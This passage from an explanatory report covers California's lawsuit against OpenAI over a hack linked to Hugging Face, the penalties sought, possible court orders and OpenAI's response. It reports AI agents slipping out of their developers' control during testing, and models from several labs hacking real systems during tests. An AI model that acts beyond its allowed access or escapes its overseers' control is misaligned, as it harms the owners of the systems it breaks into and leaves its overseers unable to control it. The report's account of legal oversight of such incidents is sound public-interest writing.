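State officials in the United States have used older laws instead. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes him calling the attack "entirely foreseeable".

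California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of ignoring warning signs, monitoring its experiments poorly and misleading the public about safety. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit names both the company and the OpenAI Foundation. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

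California relies on its Unfair Competition Law and on the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. It wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. They could be far higher if it counted a violation for every customer OpenAI had misled.

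The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, which could have more effect than the fines. Under such an order, OpenAI would risk contempt if it disobeyed, and its staff would have a legal reason to stop a suspicious run. But a judge would find it hard to write an order precise enough to enforce, given how quickly models and monitors change. A lawsuit based partly on a company's own disclosures may make other companies less willing to publish similarly detailed accounts.

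In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. Pusateri pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and said the company would keep working with the attorney general. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during tests, so OpenAI is right that the problem is wider, but this does not answer the allegation that it ignored warnings. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and wrote in a blog post the same day that they "should have".
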